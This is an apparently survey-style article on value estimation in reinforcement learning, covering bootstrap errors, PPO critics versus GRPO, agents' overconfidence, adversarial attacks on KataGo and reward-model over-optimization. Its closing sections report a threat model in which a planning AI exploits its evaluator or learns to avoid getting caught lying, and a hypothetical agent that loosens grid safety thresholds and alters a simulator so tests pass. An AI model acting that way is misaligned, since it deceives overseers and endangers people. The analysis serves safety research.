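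None of the four standard methods tested could solve all the tasks, even with a billion steps, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well before the agents had mastered a task. Networks up to 35 times larger helped with some tasks but did not solve the problem. The same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same kind of source, so poor data probably did not cause the failures.

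To isolate the effect of length, Park and colleagues built a "combination lock", a row of states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step costs 1 until the agent reaches the end. They knew all the true values and used data that covered every state and action. They compared ordinary one-step bootstrapping with a 64-step version, whose targets add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate:

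R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ⁶³R₆₄ + γ⁶⁴V̂(s₆₄)

In a lock with 4,096 states, using 64-step updates instead of one-step updates cuts the longest chain of bootstraps from about 4,000 to about 60. As the lock was lengthened from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step agent's performance fell faster than the 64-step agent's. Its value errors were much larger, and they grew with distance from the end of the lock. Yet the gap between estimates and targets, a common check on training, was similar for both agents and would not have revealed the problem. Larger networks and slower learning helped the one-step agent little or not at all.

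This is good evidence that long chains of bootstraps cause errors in deep Q-learning. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that one-step learning always fails, since a much larger network and a very low learning rate might still make it work.

### Shorter chains and their limits

A multi-step target leaves fewer chances to add new errors. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that using h recorded rewards reduces the factor in the error bound from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). With a discount of 0.99 and 10 steps, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.5.

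A multi-step target also includes the results of whatever the recorded agent did next. Suppose a good first move leads to a state from which a better agent would get 1, but the recorded agent then blunders and gets 0. The two-step target for the good move is 0. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) argues that using a fixed number of steps can stabilize learning on long tasks but hide important short-range decisions.

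Abraham and colleagues found a clear case of this in the giant maze, where agents trained with one-step targets never reached the goal. The success rate rose to 38.4 percent with 4-step targets, then fell to 6.1 percent with 64-step targets. Their own method keeps one-step targets but uses longer recorded paths to check the estimates. If every step costs 1 and a recorded path reaches the goal in 5 steps, the best achievable value at its start can't be below −5, ignoring discounting, so training raises any lower estimate. The check can also lower estimates that are too high. If a recorded path takes two steps from state P to state Q, and an action at Q has an estimate of +3, the best value at P would have to be at least 1. If the estimate at P is −4, training lowers the estimate at Q. With 64-step paths, agents trained this way reached the goal 75.7 percent of the time, and their estimates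 did not diverge.

The reasoning is exact only if the environment has no randomness, because one lucky path doesn't show what an agent can expect on average. When Abraham and colleagues added noise to the robot's movements, their method still did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level they tried.

Some ways of shortening a task lose information that no algorithm can recover. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) construct an example in which a greedy action earns a reward of 1 per step but leads to a large penalty at the end. If the agent counts only the first 11 rewards, being greedy seems worth 11. With a final penalty of 100, its actual value is −89, while being patient is worth 0. They prove that agents which learn only from short segments can't always tell good policies from bad ones, even with unlimited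 data. This objection is weaker against the multi-step targets above, because they end with an estimate of all later rewards. That estimate can include the penalty, provided the state records whether the agent has been greedy.

The order in which estimates are learned also matters. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, study agents that estimate how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. Their method, DCRL, repeatedly splits each recorded path in half until it reaches single steps, so a path of 2,048 steps needs only 11 levels of halving. It learns the lengths of the shortest pieces first, then adds them up to train its estimates for longer pieces. Because a recorded path may not be the shortest one, DCRL uses a second training objective to look for shortcuts that combine pieces of different paths.

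Jeon and Lee tested this by comparing DCRL with 64-step bootstrapping on combination locks with 256 to 2,048 states. They gave both methods exact values for distances up to 64 steps. In the longest lock, 64-step bootstrapping was off by an average of 9.1 steps on long distances. DCRL's error stayed nearly flat as the lock grew, and was 1.8 steps at 1,024 states. When they kept DCRL's way of splitting paths but trained on the pieces in random order, the error was about the same at 1,024 states but rose to 9.1 steps at 2,048. In the humanoid maze, DCRL succeeded 93 percent of the time when it learned short pieces first and 18 percent when it learned long pieces first.

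An error of 9 steps is less than 1 percent of these distances, so the estimates would be good enough to judge roughly how far away a goal is. But an agent choosing between two moves may need to detect a difference of one or two steps.

Jeon and Lee also compared methods on larger tasks. The table gives success rates in percent and includes SHARSA, a method by Park and colleagues that selects an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it.

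| Task | One-step bootstrapping | Multi-step bootstrapping | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 42 | 93 |
| Smaller button puzzle | 19 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Larger button puzzle | 13 | 53 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

Multi-step bootstrapping did far better than one-step bootstrapping in the maze and the puzzles, as we would expect if errors accumulate. It made almost no difference with the cubes, although the cube tasks take fewer steps than the maze. SHARSA did best there, perhaps because it also simplifies the policy. Even with perfect value estimates, an agent has to learn which of many movements leads towards a distant goal, and choosing a nearer goal first makes this easier.

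## How accurate are the value estimates used to train language models?

Developers of language models mostly avoid the long chains of bootstraps that cause problems in mazes and robot tasks. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, nearly all methods instead learn from the final score of each complete answer. But the critics used in this kind of training often fail to detect where an answer goes right or wrong.

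### What the critic does

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the usual algorithm in early language-model training. It trains a critic alongside the model. The critic is usually a second copy of the network that outputs a single number at every token instead of next-word probabilities. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, that number is the estimated probability that the answer will be correct.

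Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a maths problem. Its first step is a good one and raises the chance to 0.8. The second step contains a mistake, which lowers the chance to 0.2, and after the third step the answer turns out to be wrong. Even if the critic gets all of these probabilities right, the advantage of each step depends on how training uses them:

| Advantage | Good step | Mistake | Last step |
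|---|---|---|---|
| Next prediction minus current prediction | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Final score minus current prediction | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Final score minus average score for the problem | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first row uses bootstrapping, so the good step gets credit even though the answer failed. For the last step, the final score replaces the next prediction. In the second row, the critic is only a baseline, and the good step gets a negative advantage in this answer. Across many answers that begin with the same step, four in five would succeed, so its advantage would average 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3. PPO's λ setting blends the two methods, with λ = 0 giving the first row and λ = 1 the second.

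Bootstrapping reduces noise but makes the critic's accuracy more important. Errors in a baseline cancel out on average, but an error in the critic's prediction for the next state depends on which action the model took, so it can push the policy in the wrong direction however much data there is.

### Why developers dropped the critic, and why some brought it back

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes the approach in the third row of the table. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and their average score replaces the critic. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The standard version then divides these by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

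Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. The developers did so because GRPO needs less memory, is simpler to implement and does not depend on unreliable value estimates. Methods without critics still dominated in mid-2026, when Yang and colleagues published their survey.

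GRPO becomes less efficient as tasks get longer. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal, where one task can take more than 300 tool calls. On hard tasks, every attempt in a group may fail, in which case all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Repeating each task also leaves less computing time for other tasks, and the group's average isn't available until the slowest attempt has finished. A critic can provide a baseline for a single attempt.

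A model trained with GRPO solved 51.7 percent of the tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 after 10 training steps and the same share after 20. PPO raised the score from 49.4 to 64.0 percent, but over more than 100 steps, so these figures don't show what score GRPO would have reached with as many steps.

### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li and colleagues restarted answers from many points, as described earlier. The measured chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate barely moved, and sometimes the estimate moved in the opposite direction. They call this *value flattening*.

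They trace it partly to the way the critic learns. At every token, training pushes the prediction towards the same final score, R. If v_t is the prediction at token t, and v̄ is the average prediction over the T tokens of the answer, the average squared loss splits exactly into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The first part measures how far the average prediction is from the score. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so any variation adds to the loss. In the three-step example, the correct predictions of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31, while a critic that predicts 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25.

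This penalty can't fully explain flattening, because the true values still minimize the squared loss over all possible answers. After the good step, four in five answers succeed, so the average loss is 0.16 for a prediction of 0.8 and 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5. But a critic is rarely trained on the same partial answer twice. It has to learn from one outcome per answer, and that outcome doesn't directly show which step made the difference.

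Li and colleagues suggest a second cause. Neighbouring points in an answer differ by a single token, and the critic represents them almost identically. A long answer therefore produces thousands of similar updates towards one score, which pull the predictions together. Li and colleagues found that the updates from two points became less alike as the distance between the points grew.

Li and colleagues also tested for flattening outside language, using FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid and tries not to fall into holes. The return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the true value of each square is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As the grid grew, the critic's estimates became smoother across the squares and less accurate. However, they kept the training settings fixed, so some of the decline may be due to too little training for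 the larger grids.

The proposed remedy is to train the critic at only three points, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through each answer, with a fourth at 95 percent for long answers. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the squared error at the three points by 36, 11 and 21 percent, measured after subtracting each answer's average. These errors were measured where the critic was trained, but its estimates also followed the measured values more closely across the whole answer in all six examples the paper shows.

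The language models improved too. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems, in percent:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse critic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

The benefit of training the critic at fewer points depends on which points are used and how many. With three random points instead of fixed ones, the smaller model scored 36.6 percent, slightly below ordinary PPO. With 16 or 64 points, most of the benefit disappeared. Without the final point, 18.3 percent of the output was repetitive, compared with 1.1 percent with it.

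### Critics that know the problem but not the progress

*Unlocking the Critic* showed that a critic can score well just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Hista and Numca* by comparing a critic's estimates with the group average that GRPO uses. They kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model fixed while they trained the critic, and collected about 5,000 of the model's partial answers to roughly 1,000 maths problems. They estimated the true value of each partial answer from 20 continuations.

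| Estimate | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Average score of 40 answers to the problem | 0.164 |
| Critic, on data it had not seen | 0.161 |
| Critic, on data it had trained on | 0.152 |

Even a perfect critic could show an error of up to about 0.09 in this test, because 20 continuations give only a rough measure of each value. But the critic was hardly more accurate than the group average, and most of its estimates were very close to that average, so the second large network that PPO requires roughly reproduced GRPO's baseline.

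Partial answers contain more information than this critic used. Chen and colleagues' first method, Numca, groups answers that have produced the same numbers so far and averages their final scores. This works for calculations but not for science questions with few numbers. Their second method, Hista, compares the language model's internal representations of partial answers and averages the final scores of the most similar ones, weighted by similarity. On general maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the errors were 0.208 for the group average, 0.187 for the critic and 0.145 for Hista. Averaging two fresh continuations gave an error of 0.160, which was also lower than the critic's.

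The critic in *Unlocking the Critic* collapsed less completely. It could rank attempts at the same problem, but only after the model had written a large part of each answer.

### Bigger critics and critics that reason

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that larger critics had about the same average error as smaller ones. They trained critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed language model, Qwen3-8B. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of data for each size and repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. The average error varied sharply from seed to seed.

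A suspected cause of inaccurate value estimates is the way the critic computes them. An ordinary critic computes each estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more steps of computation than this allows, however wide the layers are. These results concern specially constructed problems, so they don't prove that maths answers are too hard to evaluate in one pass, but they are a reason to try a critic that can take more steps.

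Shan and colleagues therefore built a *generative critic*, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size of the language model and its recent average score. They first trained the critic to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5, then rewarded it according to

1 − (r − v̂)²,

where r is the actual outcome and v̂ is the critic's score divided by 10. At every size this critic had a lower error than the ordinary kind, and its error fell steadily as its size increased.

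GPT-5 was a poor critic. Given the same prompt, it had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. The true value of a partial solution depends on both whether it is sound so far and how well the model writing it will continue. A stronger model might easily correctly finish a solution that a weaker one will probably get wrong.

The generative critic was also better at choosing among possible next steps. With two candidates, it picked the better one 71 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for an ordinary critic. With eight, it picked the best one 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary critic and 12.5 percent for guessing. These success rates are still low for using a critic to steer an answer while the model writes it.

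In full training runs, the generative critic led to an average accuracy of 51.9 percent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4 with an ordinary critic and 50.2 with GRPO. The more accurate critic helped, but the improvement was small given that each training step took about 2.1 times the resources of a standard PPO step.

### When an inaccurate critic still helps

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the task, how heavily PPO bootstrapped from its critic, and the batch size, which is the number of attempts used for each update.

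Every update moves the policy in a direction estimated from a batch. A bootstrapped critic can bias that direction, but it can also make it less noisy. Larger batches reduce the noise and leave the bias unchanged. Wei and colleagues approximate the result as

expected agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B).

Agreement here is the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the ideal one, so 1 means that they are the same. B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the agreement that an unlimited batch would reach. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has no bias, so c = 1, but has ν = 1,000:

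| Batch size | PPO with a biased critic | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The biased critic gives the better direction until the batch reaches 1,500 attempts, and GRPO does better after that.

In the training runs, PPO had a clear lead over GRPO only with smaller batches. On maths problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, 91 GPU-hours instead of 342.

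The critic was more useful in longer tasks. In Pendulum, a simple control task, GRPO needed 4 attempts per batch to overtake the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO when episodes lasted 5 actions, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. This supports the case for critics in long agent tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute.

Wei and colleagues also measured the update directions on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They estimated the ideal direction from about two million attempts. From update 500 onwards, PPO's average direction was always further from the ideal than GRPO's, but it was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline did almost exactly as well as a lightly bootstrapped one, so the benefit did not require bootstrapping.

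The critics in these experiments had advantages that many others lack, so an ordinary critic might help less. In the language-model runs, they began training before the policy did, and they could see reference solutions or grading tests hidden from the policy. The terminal results also come from one training run per setting.

An inaccurate value estimate can still be useful in training, because training averages over many attempts and a baseline only has to remove some of the noise. The same estimate may be useless for deciding whether to abandon a half-written answer. That decision depends on how the chance of success has changed since the start, and a critic whose estimates barely change as the answer is written does not track this.

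### Starting with a bad critic

A critic can also be so inaccurate that it adds noise. In the T1 project, Yang, Shi and colleagues tracked this with the *explained variance*:

1 − variance of (return − estimate) / variance of return

Perfect value estimates have an explained variance of 1, and a critic that gives the same number everywhere scores 0. In one run, Yang and colleagues began training the policy with an untrained critic. Its explained variance started at −33.6, which means the variance of its errors was about 35 times that of the returns, and it was below zero for 30 of the 58 steps they recorded. For their main run, they first trained the critic on a separate set of 14,601 tasks. That critic's explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

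The two runs used different tasks and rewards, so the warm-up may not account for the whole difference. A high explained variance also doesn't rule out flattening. Returns in the main run depended on how many tests an attempt passed, and some tasks had many more tests than others, so a critic could have reached a high value largely by distinguishing between tasks.

In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, a higher learning rate for the critic brought its explained variance above zero at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward did not improve. Yang and colleagues concluded that the reward was the obstacle, because most attempts at hard tasks scored zero even if they had made progress. Predicting those zeros more accurately could not help the policy learn which attempts had come closer to succeeding.

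### Can agents predict their own success?

A language model can also state in words how likely it is to complete a task. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that probability is a value estimate, although no critic produces it.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks. A fresh copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after inspecting the finished code. The ranking columns give the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

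| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and seeing the finished code did not help them tell successes from failures. The slight decline in ranking could be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks. Asking the models to look for bugs first made their estimates more realistic. But GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for successes and failures, so its calibration improved but its ranking did not.

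Newer models also overestimate their own success. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own attempt and predicted its score on hidden tests. Every model's average prediction was too high, by 13 points (Beam 1.0) to 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon), although the models were told in the prompt that the hidden tests differed from those used during development. Predictions made before starting work are no better. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the models overestimated their success on one set of terminal tasks by 13 to 38 percentage points.

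Models can also be underconfident. In *rTaste* (2026), models designed small research experiments and predicted whether particular results would occur. GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. The models were predicting results rather than success, since an experiment can succeed as research whether or not the expected result occurs.

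The errors matter when a model decides which tasks to attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models choices in which failure carried a penalty. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, but they chose poorly because those estimates were too optimistic.

Training can correct much of this. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks. The training reward included the squared-error formula that Shan and colleagues used for their generative critic. On average, this formula gives the highest reward when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agent could recognize many of the tasks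 it would fail, but like the critics in PPO, it was much less able to tell which attempts at the same task would succeed.

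## What happens when something searches for an estimate's mistakes?

A critic can be accurate in almost every situation an agent ordinarily meets and still be badly wrong in a rare one. Ordinary testing will probably miss it, but an opponent can search for it.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for such situations in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move.

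Researchers trained an *adversary*, a program that repeatedly plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When the adversary looks ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it has no access to the network's weights. It first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones once it was winning.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary led KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second adversary against the protected version, with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, the second adversary won 95.7 percent of games against the protected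 version and 97.3 percent against the unprotected one.

This adversary loses to human amateurs, so it does not win by playing good Go. A Go expert on the research team learned its method from the game records and won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of beating the adversary at over 99 percent. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the adversary captured the ring. The reward was correct, because the rules of Go settle who has won. But KataGo learned its estimates from games against itself, so they predict the results of games between two copies of KataGo. If both copies overlook the threat to a ring, neither will carry it out. An estimate of 99 percent could therefore be nearly right for self-play but useless against an opponent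 that uses the attack.

### More look-ahead and more training

Giving KataGo more time to think made it harder to beat, but did not make it safe:

| Positions searched per move | Games played | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true rate in the last row could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Look-ahead helps when it reaches the capture. When it stops earlier, KataGo relies on its network's estimate of the position it has reached, and that estimate contains the same mistake.

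In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It still captured rings, and its win rate recovered to 47 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5 percent when it searched 100,000.

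*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the KataGo developers' method of training from example positions. KataGo trained this way never lost to the original adversary, but a new adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network when the network searched 512 positions per move. The new adversary used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing them. Another adversary went back to capturing rings and won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network, which searched 65,536 positions per move.

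Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon learned to beat each adversary it trained against in over 95 percent of games. They then trained a new adversary that had played none of the intermediate versions. It used less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power and won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and ring attacks beat that version too. They now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because playing only against an equal gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

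Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find these variations similar and about equally easy to avoid, but KataGo apparently had to learn each one separately. Retraining made KataGo harder to attack, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more retraining could make it impractical to exploit.

### Searching without an opponent

An agent can find its evaluator's mistakes even without an opponent. Whenever it picks the option with the highest estimate from among many, it also selects for overestimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

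The simplest case in language models is *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Reward models differ from critics, but both are learned evaluators, and search can exploit errors in either.

Ordinary noise does not make this kind of search harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if the noise is independent of quality and both are normally distributed, an answer's expected quality always rises with its score. The chosen answer's expected quality is lower than its score, but drawing more answers still raises it.

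Rare large errors have a different effect. Suppose quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, but one answer in 1,000 has a feature that makes the reward model's score far too high. Such an answer scores 10, but its quality is −3, where 0 is average.

| Answers sampled | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average quality | Quality if no answer fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|
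| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 8.01 | −1.05 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | −3.00 | 2.72 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while the quality rises at first and then falls sharply. A developer who checked the reward model on 100 typical answers would miss the bad answers it overrates about nine times in ten. Best-of-1,000 sampling draws at least one of these answers 63 percent of the time, and whenever it does, it selects one.

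### How over-optimization looks in practice

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this pattern carefully. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimized against those, and scored the results with the large model. This score, which they call the gold reward, rose at first and later fell.

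For best-of-n sampling, the change in gold reward closely followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary output, and d² is the KL divergence. The constant α reflects how fast the gain rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers to choose from and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization.

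Reinforcement learning against the reward model produced a similar rise and fall, but the formula has log d in place of the last d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

Later work explains why good average accuracy gives so little protection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its mean squared error ε² on the language model's typical answers. Let C describe how far the target departs from typical output, so that C = 100 means always giving an answer from the best 1 percent. They prove that for any method of choosing answers, there is a case in which it falls short of the target by at least

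¼ √(C × ε²).

If the typical error is 0.1, this is 0.10 for C = 16 and 0.25 for C = 100. The same average error guarantees less when one wants more exceptional answers. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n sampling gets worse once n is large enough. Their alternative accepts or rejects answers at random, favouring high scores but staying fairly close to the model's ordinary output. They prove that its performance does not decline as n grows.

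In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found this remedy too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers alike. They instead train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They then lower each answer's score by a multiple of the network's error on that answer, because the error tends to be larger on unusual answers.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model and n answers per question, with n up to 512. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

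| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Competition maths | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Mixed hard reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline in school maths, the only subject it was trained on. More surprisingly, the method in the last column did best on the two harder sets, even though it doesn't use the reward model's score and just picks the answer that looks most typical. On those questions the reward model seems to have done more harm than good, and a better search method could not have fixed that.

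The best remedy also depends on the measure of success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) compare methods by win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a method's answers win. Best-of-n sampling can still over-optimize when judged this way. They describe a variant that provably removes the problem, and prove that earlier alternatives are suboptimal for win rate.

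More training data for the reward model helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable improvement that is roughly proportional to

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of human comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. In their experiments a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best gain grew with √(log M) as predicted, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted about as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40 percent.

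The formula also implies that K should grow with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimization. But Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the 70-billion-parameter model, and a developer who has only the reward model can't locate it.

### The argument about capable planners

Researchers who worry about future AI systems extend this reasoning from answers to plans. Their argument has three premises:

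1. A capable agent will choose what to do by generating plans and comparing them with a learned evaluator.
2. The evaluator will overrate some possible plans by a large margin.
3. The agent's search will be wide enough to find some of those plans.

The agent will therefore tend to choose plans that its evaluator overrates, and this gets worse as the search gets wider. The result is dangerous only if some of the overrated plans are harmful and not just disappointing.

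Steven Byrnes describes an agent of this kind in *My AGI Threat Model*. The agent has a model of the world that predicts what a plan would lead to, a value function that judges whether that outcome is desirable, and a planner that looks for plans with high values. The value function learns from rewards by something like TD learning and keeps learning while the agent is in use. Byrnes expects most developers to use simple rewards, such as a reward for correct answers to maths problems.

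He gives several reasons to expect errors in the value function. Rewards respond to what has happened, but the value function must also judge ideas that no reward has tested, such as altering the agent's own reward system. The same history of rewards can also fit different values. An agent punished for lying may learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. The learning process may credit the wrong cause, as when someone coming down with flu mistakes butterflies in the stomach for love. Finally, an agent's concepts can change. If it aims to do what a person wants and then learns that people want contradictory things, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

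These reasons make the second premise plausible, but they don't show how large the errors will be or that a search will reach them. The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Best-of-n sampling reaches errors easily, as the Go adversaries did. But when Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did. They warn against extrapolating from this result, because neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its evaluator deliberately.

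### When would the result be a catastrophe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to state the conditions exactly. In their model, the agent predicts outcomes perfectly, but its reward is an imperfect copy of what its designer wants. In one example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

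Acting at random would be much safer, because it takes skill to do this much damage. Marklund and colleagues therefore define a catastrophe as a result well below what an agent with no knowledge at all would achieve. They prove that avoiding one requires the reward to carry at least

(1/p) × D( v, u )

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about. The safety threshold is v, and u is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. D(v, u) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that does so with probability u.

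If v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 and the reward needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is tiny compared with training data. The requirement becomes impractical only if D is enormous or p is far smaller. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would be impractical, because describing a single safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and a designer would need millions or billions of outcomes as fallbacks.

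What happens depends on how well judgments about one outcome carry over to others. The basic theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but still assumes that knowing one group's value does not help predict another's. People and reward models generalize more than that, though not perfectly. The theorem shows that catastrophe follows from certain conditions, but not how closely real systems meet them.

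### Limiting the search

If a wide search causes the problem, a narrower one should help. In the example with rare misleading answers, choosing the best of 10 was safe and useful. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some reward combined with some limited amount of optimization does better than acting without knowledge. The law does not specify that amount.

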